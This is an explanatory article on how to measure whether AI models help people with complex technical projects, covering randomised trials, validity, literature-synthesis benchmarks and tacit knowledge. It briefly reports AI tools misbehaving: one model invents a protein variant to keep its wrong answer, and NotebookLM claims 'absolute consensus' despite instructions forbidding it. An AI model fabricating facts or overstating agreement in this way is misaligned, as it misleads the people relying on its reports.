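# How to measure whether AI models help people complete complex technical projects

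## What uplift is and why it cannot be observed directly

Uplift is the change in a person's or team's performance caused by access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. These are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code on request. Measuring uplift requires comparing what people achieve with the model to what the same people would have achieved without it. This second outcome, called the counterfactual, did not happen, so researchers cannot observe it. They have to estimate it, usually with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI.

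Developers of AI models want to measure uplift because a model that explains chemistry to a student may also explain it to someone who means harm, and the danger depends on how much further that person gets than with a search engine and a library. Firms that pay for AI want to know whether their staff produce more or better work with it. Governments have begun to write evaluation into law. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. It adds that most evaluations in use compare AI systems with one another and often miss the effect on the people who use them. The paper draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised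 trials and seven looked at worst-case misuse by an attacker. Three will probably never be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways organisations use the word "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) kept the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. "Uplift" also suggests a gain, unlike the neutral statistical term "treatment effect". Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer because some studies find no gain. When measured, uplift can be positive, zero or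 negative.

### One project with two possible outcomes

For example, a team of four might have to build a buoy that measures dissolved oxygen at sea for six months without maintenance. The knowledge they need exists, but it is spread across the literature of several fields. Electrochemists know how an oxygen sensor drifts as it ages, marine biologists know what will grow on it, and specialists in low-power electronics know how to make the battery last six months. The team may or may not have an AI model to consult.

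Take as the outcome, Y, the number of weeks out of 26 for which the buoy returns usable readings. Y(1) is the result that the team would get with the AI. Y(0) is the result that the same team, in the same half-year, would get without it. The uplift for one team is Y(1) − Y(0), and the uplift for a population of such teams is the average of that difference:

uplift = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the teams. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. The team builds its buoy once, and whichever way it does so, the other number stays unknown. A second buoy, built without the AI, would not supply it: by then the team has learned from the first one, possibly from the AI itself, and the weather has changed as well.

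Here are six invented teams with both columns filled in, which no real researcher could do.

| Team | Weeks without AI, Y(0) | Weeks with AI, Y(1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| B | 18 | 22 | +4 |
| C | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| D | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| E | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| F | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 12 | 16 | +4 |

The uplift is four weeks. Team F would do worse with the AI, perhaps because it would follow a confident but wrong suggestion about the sensor.

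Suppose the teams decide for themselves, and A, B and C, who are the strongest anyway, sign up for the AI. An observer then sees an average of 20.7 weeks with AI and 7.3 weeks without, a gap of 13.3 weeks. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = (average of Y(1) − Y(0) among users) + (average Y(0) of users − average Y(0) of non-users)

In this case 13.3 = 4 + 9.3. The 9.3 weeks are a selection effect, a bias that arises because the teams that took up the AI differ from those that did not. More data will not remove it, because even a million teams that chose for themselves in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer.

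If a lottery picks the three teams that get the AI, there are 20 possible draws. The average gap over all 20 is exactly four weeks, because every team has the same chance of landing in either group. A single draw can still be far from that average. If A, D and F get the AI, the gap is two weeks. If D, E and F get it, the gap is −5.3 weeks and the AI looks harmful. Larger trials narrow this spread, and researchers report the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Even a very large trial estimates only the average effect. It would not reveal Team F's loss, because researchers can observe each team either with the AI or without it, but not both.

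Assigning teams by lottery works only if "with AI" means the same thing throughout the study and the control group, the teams without the AI under test, stays without it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees reported problems with both conditions, because models change during a study and AI tools are gradually added to everyday software.

### Absolute and relative effects

A project's outcome can also be just success or failure. Suppose the buoy counts as a success if it works for the full six months. An AI that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% has an absolute effect of one percentage point and a relative effect of 100%. An AI that raises it from 50% to 60% has an absolute effect of ten points and a relative effect of 20%. Among 1,000 teams, the first AI would produce 10 extra working buoys and the second would produce 100.

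A firm that sells buoys should look at the absolute effect, because each additional working buoy is worth about the same. A developer worried about a catastrophe should also look at the absolute effect, but would multiply the one-point increase by a far greater loss and may find the result intolerable. The relative effect is useful for applying a result to people with a different baseline, but only if the ratio is the same in both groups, which needs to be checked. If a report gives only one of the two effects and omits the baseline, readers cannot calculate the other.

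Small absolute effects are also hard to detect. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 2,300 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 385 per group to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in all.

### Capability, assisted work, access and learning

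Discussions of uplift often conflate four quantities. One is the model's capability, meaning what it can do without human help (the AI-alone condition). An examiner could measure this by giving a model the buoy's specification and grading the design it produces. A high grade does not establish how much the model will help the team, because its members may never ask the right question, may disbelieve a correct answer, or may already know it.

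Assisted performance is what people and the model achieve together, which is 16 weeks in the table. People would have achieved 12 of those weeks without the AI, so a company that presents an impressive buoy built with its model has not yet shown any uplift.

The four-week difference is the average effect of having access to the AI, and the average includes people who never open it. If half of the teams with access ignore the model, and access changes nothing for them, then an average gain of four weeks means an average gain of eight among the teams that use it. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everybody needs the four-week figure, but an estimate of what a determined user could do should be closer to eight weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the condition that researchers assign from how people then divide the work between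 themselves and the model. Trials randomise the assigned condition, but participants decide how to divide the work, and researchers see at most part of that division.

Studies can also test what people have learned once they no longer have the AI. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six colleagues at Google did this with 133 patent lawyers from 11 American firms and published the results in autumn 2026. They randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to receive a Google drafting assistant, while the other 43 kept their usual tools. At 10 days and again at 90 days, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes, and only the first group could use the AI. At 90 days, everyone also corrected a faulty draft without it. Attorneys from an outside firm marked the work without knowing who had been given the assistant. Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary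 of the paper, describes the design in detail.

Drafts by lawyers with AI access scored 0.34 of the control group's standard deviation higher at ten days, which Google equates with a rise of about ten percentile points, and 0.38 higher at 90 days. The lawyers saved little time, if any. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports their own estimate of about ten minutes saved out of 112 in the first round, and at 90 days the saving was statistically inconclusive. On the unaided correction task, lawyers with at least seven years in practice who had used the AI scored 0.45 standard deviations above comparable lawyers in the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them scored high and more scored low. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’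 says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

The evidence for the second half of that phrase is thin. Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, seven of them in the control group. If their scores varied about as much as everyone else's, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate. That range includes both the seniors' gain of 0.45 and a large loss. The trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, which would have narrowed the interval. Google also supplied the tool, paid for the trial and employed six of the seven authors, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

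Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied learning over about an hour in research published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, they gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Programmers with an AI assistant took about 23 minutes on average, and those with only documentation and web search took about 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On a quiz afterward, the AI group scored around 50% and the control group around 65%. The Decoder gives the loss as "17 percent", but a fall from 65 to 50 is 15 points, or 23% in relative terms, so the 17 is probably in percentage points.

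Within the AI group, programmers who had the assistant write code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86% on the quiz, while those who delegated everything averaged 39%. Because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, we can't tell from these scores whether questioning it helped, though it may be good advice. More curious or more able people may have asked more questions, which is the same problem as with teams A, B and C.

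Other trials have found that AI use can either raise or lower later unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews a trial with roughly a thousand high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, who did better on an unaided task if they had used AI for the step before it. The researchers credit the better groundwork that AI helped produce, so the advantage may have come from the students' notes as much as from their own skill. A good assisted result therefore doesn't show whether skill rose or fell. This matters for the buoy team because they will have to work unaided if the sensor fails offshore and they can't connect to the model.

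### Three kinds of validity

Researchers group the ways a trial can mislead by three kinds of validity, which Paskov and colleagues take from an older tradition in social science. Construct validity is how closely a study's procedures and measurements match what it is meant to study. Internal validity is how far the study meets the conditions for attributing the difference between its groups to the AI. External validity is how far the effect carries over to other people, settings and outcomes.

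The patent trial has weaknesses in construct, internal and external validity. According to Park, Google updated the assistant several times during the trial, so the "with AI" condition changed between the first month and the last, which weakens construct validity. About a third of the lawyers in each group never finished the final task. The equal shares are reassuring for internal validity, but the lawyers who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other. All the lawyers came from firms that draft patents for Google, used a tool that was not on the market, and worked on exercises limited to a few hours, so how far the result extends to a four-person buoy project is a matter of judgement.

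Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. A researcher could ask 400 teams to design only the buoy's sensor housing, in one afternoon, in a supervised room with the model version fixed. The comparison would be tightly controlled, but it would not show whether the buoy still works in its fifth month.

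## Whether combining scattered literature is harder than finding facts

An AI model could help the buoy team with retrieval, which means finding a fact or passage that some source states, such as how fast a given oxygen sensor drifts. It could also help with synthesis, which means combining several sources into a conclusion or design that none of them states. For example, it could work out how often this buoy has to clean its sensor, in this water, if one set of batteries is to last six months. The team already has search engines, so a model that only retrieves may add little. If synthesis is a separate difficulty and a model can overcome it, the uplift could be much larger, and a test made up of look-up questions would miss it.

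### The steps of synthesis

The fields the team needs do not share a vocabulary. Marine biologists write about biofouling, the growth of organisms on wet surfaces, while an electronics engineer may record the same growth only as a loss of signal. A search for one term misses papers that use the other. A single term can also have two meanings. Meteorologists use "Spanish plume" both for a stream of warm, dry air high above western Europe and for the whole weather pattern around it, which has caused confusion in their literature.

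Someone then has to extract the right claims from the papers. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 103 research tasks, one of which was to tabulate studies of brain stimulation. One system gave a study's sample size as 20, the number in the abstract, but only 18 people finished the experiment, according to a later section of the paper.

The claims also need a common scale. Oceanographers often give dissolved oxygen in micromoles per kilogram of seawater, and engineers in milligrams per litre. Converting between them requires the water's density, which depends on temperature and salinity. Some results can't be converted at all. For example, a sensor's drift in a clean laboratory tank is a different quantity from its drift in a harbour. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, a neuroscience paper,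 points out that studies with different methods may have no established basis for comparison.

Sources can contradict a model's own guess as well as each other. One of Tang and colleagues' questions describes a sore-throat drug and asks for its target protein, which is 604 amino acids long. A model without search named the right enzyme, but one with search guessed a sodium channel involved in pain. It then found that this channel has about 1,956 amino acids, which ruled out the guess, but it invented a 604-amino-acid version of the channel instead of changing its answer.

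When several papers agree, the team has to ask whether they are independent. Suppose five papers recommend a copper guard against fouling. If all five rely on the same sea trial, the team has one piece of evidence, not five. By the standard formula, n reports whose errors have a correlation r with one another are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reports. Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had AI tools write reviews of the Spanish-plume literature, and one tool described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several articles do the same. The 1968 paper that first described the mechanism has warm, dry air above a moist layer, so the articles shared an error and the tool reproduced it.

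Gaps in the literature are hard to notice because usually no passage describes them. If nobody has run the team's sensor at sea for longer than four months, probably no paper reports this. The team learns it only by listing what people have tested and seeing what is missing. Only then can the team draw its conclusion, which might be a cleaning interval, a battery size or a decision to buy a different sensor. Some of what the team needs to know, such as how to seal a connector well, may not be written down anywhere.

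### A connection that nobody had published

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson published the first clear case of what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". It concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One body of research had linked the syndrome to abnormally viscous blood, and another had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), no publication had directly connected the two bodies of research.

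Swanson argued that A changes B and B matters in C, so A may affect C. A competent search would have returned either premise, but no search could have returned the conclusion, because nobody before Swanson had combined them. Useful pairs are hard to spot because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the literature. A collection of 1,000 findings contains 499,500 pairs, nearly all of them worthless. Swanson's conclusion was also only a hypothesis. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, and finding out takes a trial with patients.

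King says such connections are missed because nobody can read and integrate all the relevant papers. If that were the only reason, a machine that reads more would make more of these connections, and synthesis would look more like retrieval on a larger scale.

### Whether synthesis is only repeated retrieval

Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the buoy's design needs 20 facts and a model finds each one with probability 0.95. If success on one fact is independent of success on the others, the model finds all 20 with probability

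0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If a design requires 20 facts and a model has an independent 0.95 probability of getting each one right, it would fail on nearly two designs out of three, even if it combined facts perfectly. With a probability of 0.99 per fact, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.82, and with 0.90 it is 0.12. A model can therefore score very well on single-fact questions and poorly on combined ones, so a low score on combined questions does not by itself show that the model is weak at synthesis.

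The figure of 0.36 assumes that misses are independent. If all the misses fall on the same 5% of designs, the model finds every fact for the other 95%. If no design has more than one miss, every design lacks exactly one fact, because 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the model completes none. In practice misses often cluster. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, search for articles without a library login, it found none from five of the seven publisher groups. A team that needed two papers from one of those groups would have missed both. Such clustering raises the chance of finding a complete set, so multiplying single-fact rates tends to understate that chance. The calculation also treats every fact as essential, but real designs can often tolerate a rough value.

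If errors compound, accuracy should fall as a question requires more linked look-ups. Tang and colleagues tested this with 39 questions about scientific databases that each took between two and six look-ups. Human accuracy fell steadily, from 67% on questions with two look-ups to 25% on those with six. The AI systems showed no such pattern. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source research agent, scored 44%, 50%, 25%, 63% and 25% as the number of look-ups rose. These percentages imply only four to ten questions for each number of look-ups, so one answer moves a score by 10 to 25 points, which could easily hide a real decline. Tang and colleagues suggest another explanation: models often guess the final answer from what they learned in training and then search to confirm it. A model that does this skips most of the look-ups, so the number a person would need is a poor guide to how many chances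 the model has to fail.

### A test that separates finding from combining

Researchers can separate the two explanations by putting the same problem to a model in three conditions:

1. Ask for each of the 20 facts singly, with open search.
2. Ask for the finished design, with all the right documents supplied.
3. Ask for the finished design, with open search and no documents supplied.

In the first condition, they should count the designs for which the model gets all 20 facts right, rather than multiply 20 averages. This removes the need for the independence assumption. If a correct design requires every fact, then

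P(correct design) = P(all facts found) × P(correct design, given all the facts)

The first condition estimates the first factor, the second estimates the second, and the product of the two estimates predicts the score in the third condition. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 designs.

| Model | All 20 facts right, asked singly | Design right, documents supplied | Predicted with open search | Design right, open search |
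|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 95 | 38 | 38 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| R | 90 | 90 | 81 | 30 |

Model P fits the repeated-retrieval view. It scores 95 when given the right documents and 38 when it has to find them, so the difference comes from search. Model Q gets half of the designs wrong even when given the documents, so better search could not raise its score above 50. It could be having trouble reading the documents or combining them. The researchers can find out which by asking for the single facts again with the documents supplied. If Model Q then gets them all right, it can read the documents but has trouble combining them.

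Model R finds facts when asked for each one and combines them when given the documents, but with open search it scores 30, where the formula predicts 81. Asking for each fact separately tells the model which 20 facts matter, whereas open search requires it to identify them itself, which Model R can't do. Researchers who ran only the first two conditions would therefore overestimate its engineering ability.

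Supplying the documents can also give the answer away. Anyone who receives a folder with only the fish-oil papers and the Raynaud's papers already knows which two literatures to connect, which was most of Swanson's discovery. Researchers can hide the right documents among many irrelevant ones, but this also makes the reading harder, which could itself lower scores.

### What models achieve when they have to search

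The best-known low scores come from open search alone. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEEPSYNTH. Sixteen experts wrote its questions from official data on 67 countries. One question asks which countries outside the Association of Southeast Asian Nations sent Singapore at least 95% as many visitors in 2023 as in 2019, and whether they mainly came for business or tourism. A second annotator answered every question independently, and the team kept the 120 on which both answers agreed. A typical question takes seven or eight steps across about four web pages.

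Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's values that are correct with the share of all the correct values that the model gives. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, an agent that searches the web and runs code, scored highest at 8.97 and got three of the 120 answers entirely right. Without search, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 8.70, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.25, GPT-5.1 3.83 and GPT-4.1 3.46. GPT-5.2 later reached 15.6 on a smaller development set. All these models are older than the ones Al Kalbani and colleagues tested in summer 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

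DEEPSYNTH scores are also a poor guide to synthesis because they depend on long searches, file handling, arithmetic and strict formatting as well. F1 requires exact matches, so a model that writes "United States" where the answer key has "U.S." loses the point. The benchmark's second measure, in which another AI model judges the answers, is too lenient in places. In a worked example, it gives full marks to an answer of 3.6 where the correct value is 4.5. GPT-5.2 often found the right database but failed because it could not open a spreadsheet or an interactive table.

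Paul and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to early retrieval failures that spread through the later steps. They had three models report a result after each step on 40 tasks, and after a failed step the next one failed at least 91% of the time. But nearly every step failed, so a failed step would usually be followed by another whatever the cause. The best score on either of the first two steps was 12.4, and by the fifth step all three models were near zero. The final answers scored between 17 and 20, higher than any intermediate step, which is hard to explain if each step depended on the one before.

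A more informative experiment in the same paper gave models the list of steps for each question, without the intermediate answers. GPT-4.1's F1 score rose from 3.5 to 9.4, and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 3.3 to 12.9. Adding search and other tools instead raised GPT-4.1's score only to 3.8 or 5.4, depending on the software, and o3's to 9.0. Both models gained more from the steps than from the tools. They resemble Model R in this respect, although their scores stayed low even with the steps.

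The researchers also reviewed 32 failures by OWL, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1. In 15, the agent did not reach the right source. In 16, it had the correct information but drew a wrong conclusion because of faulty logic, misreading or an error in a multi-step analysis. Some failures had more than one cause. The second group suggests that synthesis is more than repeated retrieval, but it includes calculation mistakes, which few people would call a failure to combine literature.

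SciExplore, Tang and colleagues' benchmark, separates the kinds of task more clearly. Of its 103 tasks, 39 involve navigating scientific databases, 32 involve identifying a paper from a vague description, and 14 involve supplying the missing references in a passage. The other 18 require building a comparison table from many papers, as the author of a review article would. The researchers tested seven models without search (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Qwen models), retested some of them with search, and also tested three research agents. Four of the stronger systems scored as follows, in per cent.

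| System | Databases | Vaguely described paper | Missing references | Table cells right | Table rows entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 33 | 53 | 49 | 24 | 11 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 44 | 50 | 34 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 36 | 56 | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 23 | 44 | 60 | 30 | 19 |

The tables make synthesis look much harder than finding things, partly because a system can't fill in a row for a method or material it never found. OpenAI Deep Research found only 30% of the items that should have had a row and completed 19% of the rows without error, so it lost 70 percentage points to missing rows and about 11 to rows with errors. Gemini Deep Research also found 30% of the items but lost 22 points to rows with errors. Compounding accounts for some of the errors, since a row of five cells that are each right with probability 0.9 is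 entirely right only 59% of the time.

For these systems, finding the material was far harder than combining it. Tang and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone will not be enough. That may be true, but judging by their own results, it would probably help a great deal. However, they used tables from published reviews as the correct answers. Deciding which items belong in a table is partly judgement, so some of the missing rows may reflect a reasonable choice that differed from the reviewer's.

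### What better retrieval adds

If search is the main obstacle, giving the same model better search should produce much better answers. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026) tried this with a system that splits 45 million open-access papers into 250-word passages and selects the passages most relevant to a question. A language model then drafts an answer with citations, criticises the draft, searches again if it finds something missing, and checks that the cited passages support the claims.

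ScholarQABench, the benchmark used to test OpenScholar, has 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. On 100 computer science questions that each require several papers, GPT-4o alone scored 45.0 out of 100 for correctness. It scored 52.4 with ten retrieved passages and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar procedure. Without retrieval, GPT-4o also made up between 78% and 90% of its citations. Retrieval clearly helped, but because the test didn't supply a set of documents known to be complete, we can't tell whether the remaining errors came from passages the system missed or from poor use of those it had.

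The scoring doesn't isolate synthesis either. Experts listed the key ingredients of a good answer to each question, 4.4 on average, and these made up 60% of the score. The other 40% was for length, expertise, citations and supporting excerpts. A model could cover every ingredient one paper at a time, without drawing any conclusion from the papers together. Ai2, which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, reports in *Now in Nature* (2026) that the computer science questions have since developed into another benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2.

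The researchers also compared the system with people. Doctoral students and postdoctoral scientists wrote 108 answers in their own fields, using ordinary search engines and no AI, and spent just under an hour on each. Sixteen scientists then compared these with the system's answers. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's small 8-billion-parameter model 51% of the time, those from its GPT-4o version 70% of the time, and those from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the published paper, likewise says the system's answers were more helpful than the experts' "around 50% to 70% of the time".

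This is a strong result on a task that takes about an hour. Asai and colleagues attribute it mainly to the system's coverage and organisation, where a machine that can search 45 million papers has an obvious advantage over a scientist with 56 minutes. The preferences don't show that the system's answers contained conclusions missing from the papers it cited, let alone that they would help anyone build something. According to Nature Asia, the researchers emphasise that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

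### What remains difficult with every document supplied

Al Kalbani and colleagues come closest to the three-condition test. One of them, David Schultz, had led a 2025 review of the Spanish-plume literature based on 102 articles, of which 18 discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it in passing. Because the list was fixed in advance, the team could score finding, reading and synthesis separately.

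They began by asking five tools to find peer-reviewed articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume". Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, found 42 of the 102 and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, both running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini Deep Research found 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. The researchers then gave Codex and Claude Code a university library login, and they found 82 and 79. The models were the same as before, so most of the earlier shortfall came from subscription requirements and websites that block automated visitors. The search was also easier than the buoy team's would be, because every article contained the same two words.

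Next, the researchers gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, and had each fill in a database with one row per article. Codex and Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 5, supplied 201 word-for-word quotations between them. NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but of the 84 passing mentions, Claude Code wrongly classed 34 as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. The tools could copy a sentence accurately and still misjudge how much it mattered to the article. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* describes a similar pattern in earlier studies, where models extracted structured information almost as accurately as humans but struggled with inferences that need deep knowledge of a field.

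The same three tools then synthesized the literature on ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what triggers the storms. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review, rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote each one.

| Tool | Accuracy (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Accuracy (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
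|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers gave every tool a higher mark for accuracy than for insight. The paper concludes that they found little insight, which fits Anderson-Frey's ratings much better than Schultz's 4.2 for Claude Code. The two gave the same rating only 24% of the time. The instructions probably lowered the marks for insight. They required a source and page number for every claim, forbade outside knowledge and did not include any request for interpretation, so a tool could follow them perfectly and still offer little insight. On the other hand, four of the ten themes pointed to problems that the 2025 review had already identified, so the tools did not have to discover them.

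The specific mistakes are better evidence than the ratings. All three tools overstated the agreement when asked where the literature agrees. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade claiming a consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. None of the tools identified that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, a point central to the debate about where the plume originates. The tools had been given every article, so better search would not have prevented these errors. Synthesis therefore requires more than repeated retrieval, even if poor retrieval explains most of the low scores in open search.

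We don't yet know how much harder it is to combine scattered literature than to find facts. The researchers tested one topic, ran each tool once and did not have the tools write a synthesis from their own searches, so nobody can compare the second and third conditions. They also had no person write a synthesis under the same instructions for comparison. Human reviewers also overstate consensus and repeat old mistakes, as the articles that call the plume moist show.

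The tools did better at noticing gaps. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that the articles had pointed out, but Codex and Claude Code also inferred some from what was missing. Both proposed tracing the air's path across many events and identified the need for a clear definition of the plume. Codex also suggested studying plumes that produce no storms. These ideas are close to the recommendations of Schultz's own review, which the researchers had withheld from the tools. However, the review had been public for more than a year, so the models may have been trained on it. Repeating the test with an unpublished review would rule this out.

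## Telling a good summary from help that changes the project

An accurate summary of the literature may not help the buoy team, because its members may already know its contents or be unable to act on them. Evidence that an AI model helps a project ranges from weak, such as a reader's good opinion of its text, to strong, such as a finished buoy that would have failed without the model's help, and literature benchmarks provide evidence near the weak end.

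### Five levels of evidence

High ratings from readers are the weakest evidence that a model helped a project. Suppose the model writes the team a report on fouling and four marine biologists give it 4.5 out of 5. The report is probably readable and free of glaring errors, but the team may not have needed it. Ratings also depend heavily on the rater, as the two reviewers of the Spanish-plume syntheses showed.

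Questions whose answers the examiner has withheld are harder to answer. An oceanographic institute might hold unpublished records of how the team's sensor drifts, and ask the model to predict the drift after five months. Good prose won't help the model answer, and memory won't either if the records were never in its training data. However, the examiner chose the question, and the team might never think to ask it, or something other than drift might end the deployment.

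At the third level, the model's advice changes a design decision. The team now chooses a mechanical wiper to keep the sensor clean, instead of the copper guard it had planned. The change may make the project worse, since a wiper uses power and can jam. The team might also have dropped the guard a week later without any advice.

Next, the changed design passes a physical or software test. For example, the wiper keeps the sensor clean for three weeks in a harbour, or the power-control program gets through a simulated half-year. The guard needs the same test, because it might have passed too. A short harbour test also doesn't cover winter storms or whatever grows in the fifth month, and a part that passes can still make the whole system fail. The wiper might work perfectly but drain the batteries by week 15.

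The strongest evidence is that the team reaches a milestone it would have missed without the model, such as collecting 26 weeks of usable readings. One team's success can't establish this, and even a good trial that measures milestones may not show why the model helped. The model might have given sound engineering advice, or it might only have saved the team a month of library research.

Researchers can add a control group at any level, and without one, impressive results can mislead. Suppose 40 of 50 designs made with AI pass the harbour test, and 38 of 50 made without it do too. The estimated uplift is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to +20. A randomised trial that measures only ratings can be better evidence of uplift than a working buoy without a comparison, although ratings are a less important outcome.

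### Why a perfect summary can still fail

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of laser. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser sends an electric discharge through carbon dioxide at a much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers could manage. At that pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, which the builder has to prevent. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", had announced the device in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

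*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed.

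Collins explains this with the idea of tacit knowledge, which comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or verbal instructions.

Scientists deliberately left some details out of the laser papers. A member of Origin told Collins that an article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because the source laboratories did not know they mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered unimportant. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

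The electrodes are the clearest case. A source laboratory supplied the equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A perfect summary of the source's instructions would have included the equations and the apparent need for precision, and would have led its reader to attempt precise machining that wasn't necessary.

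The study is small and rests mainly on interviews. Collins found the laboratories by asking each one to name others, which favours laboratories with contacts. He checked for isolated builders by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations, but found none. He does not claim that building from print is impossible. He notes that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. He thinks a new, experimental field suits his argument unusually well, since few of the builders could have learned the skills as students.

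The literature also improved. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow the article and first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laser worked.

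### What a model can supply during the work

A team can return to an AI model after every failure, whereas a summary is finished before the building starts. The laboratory that could not machine its electrodes might have asked a model how precise they had to be. Even without information about the banister rail, the model could have usefully suggested filing a rough pair and trying them. Collins estimates that collaboration between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem.

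His definition also covers knowledge that people could write down but have not put in papers. Some of it may appear in manuals or on internet forums, which models train on. Collins's later paper divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. The buoy examples below are invented, and the last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested models on each kind separately.

| Kind | Why papers lack it | Buoy example | What a model could supply |
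|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Authors hold it back, or the journal has no room | How a rival group seals its connectors | Only what someone has disclosed elsewhere |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't think to ask | Soaking the sensor before calibration | Probably a lot, by asking the team what it did |
| Ostensive | Somebody has to point at it | What harmful fouling looks like in its first week | Some of it, if the team sends photographs |
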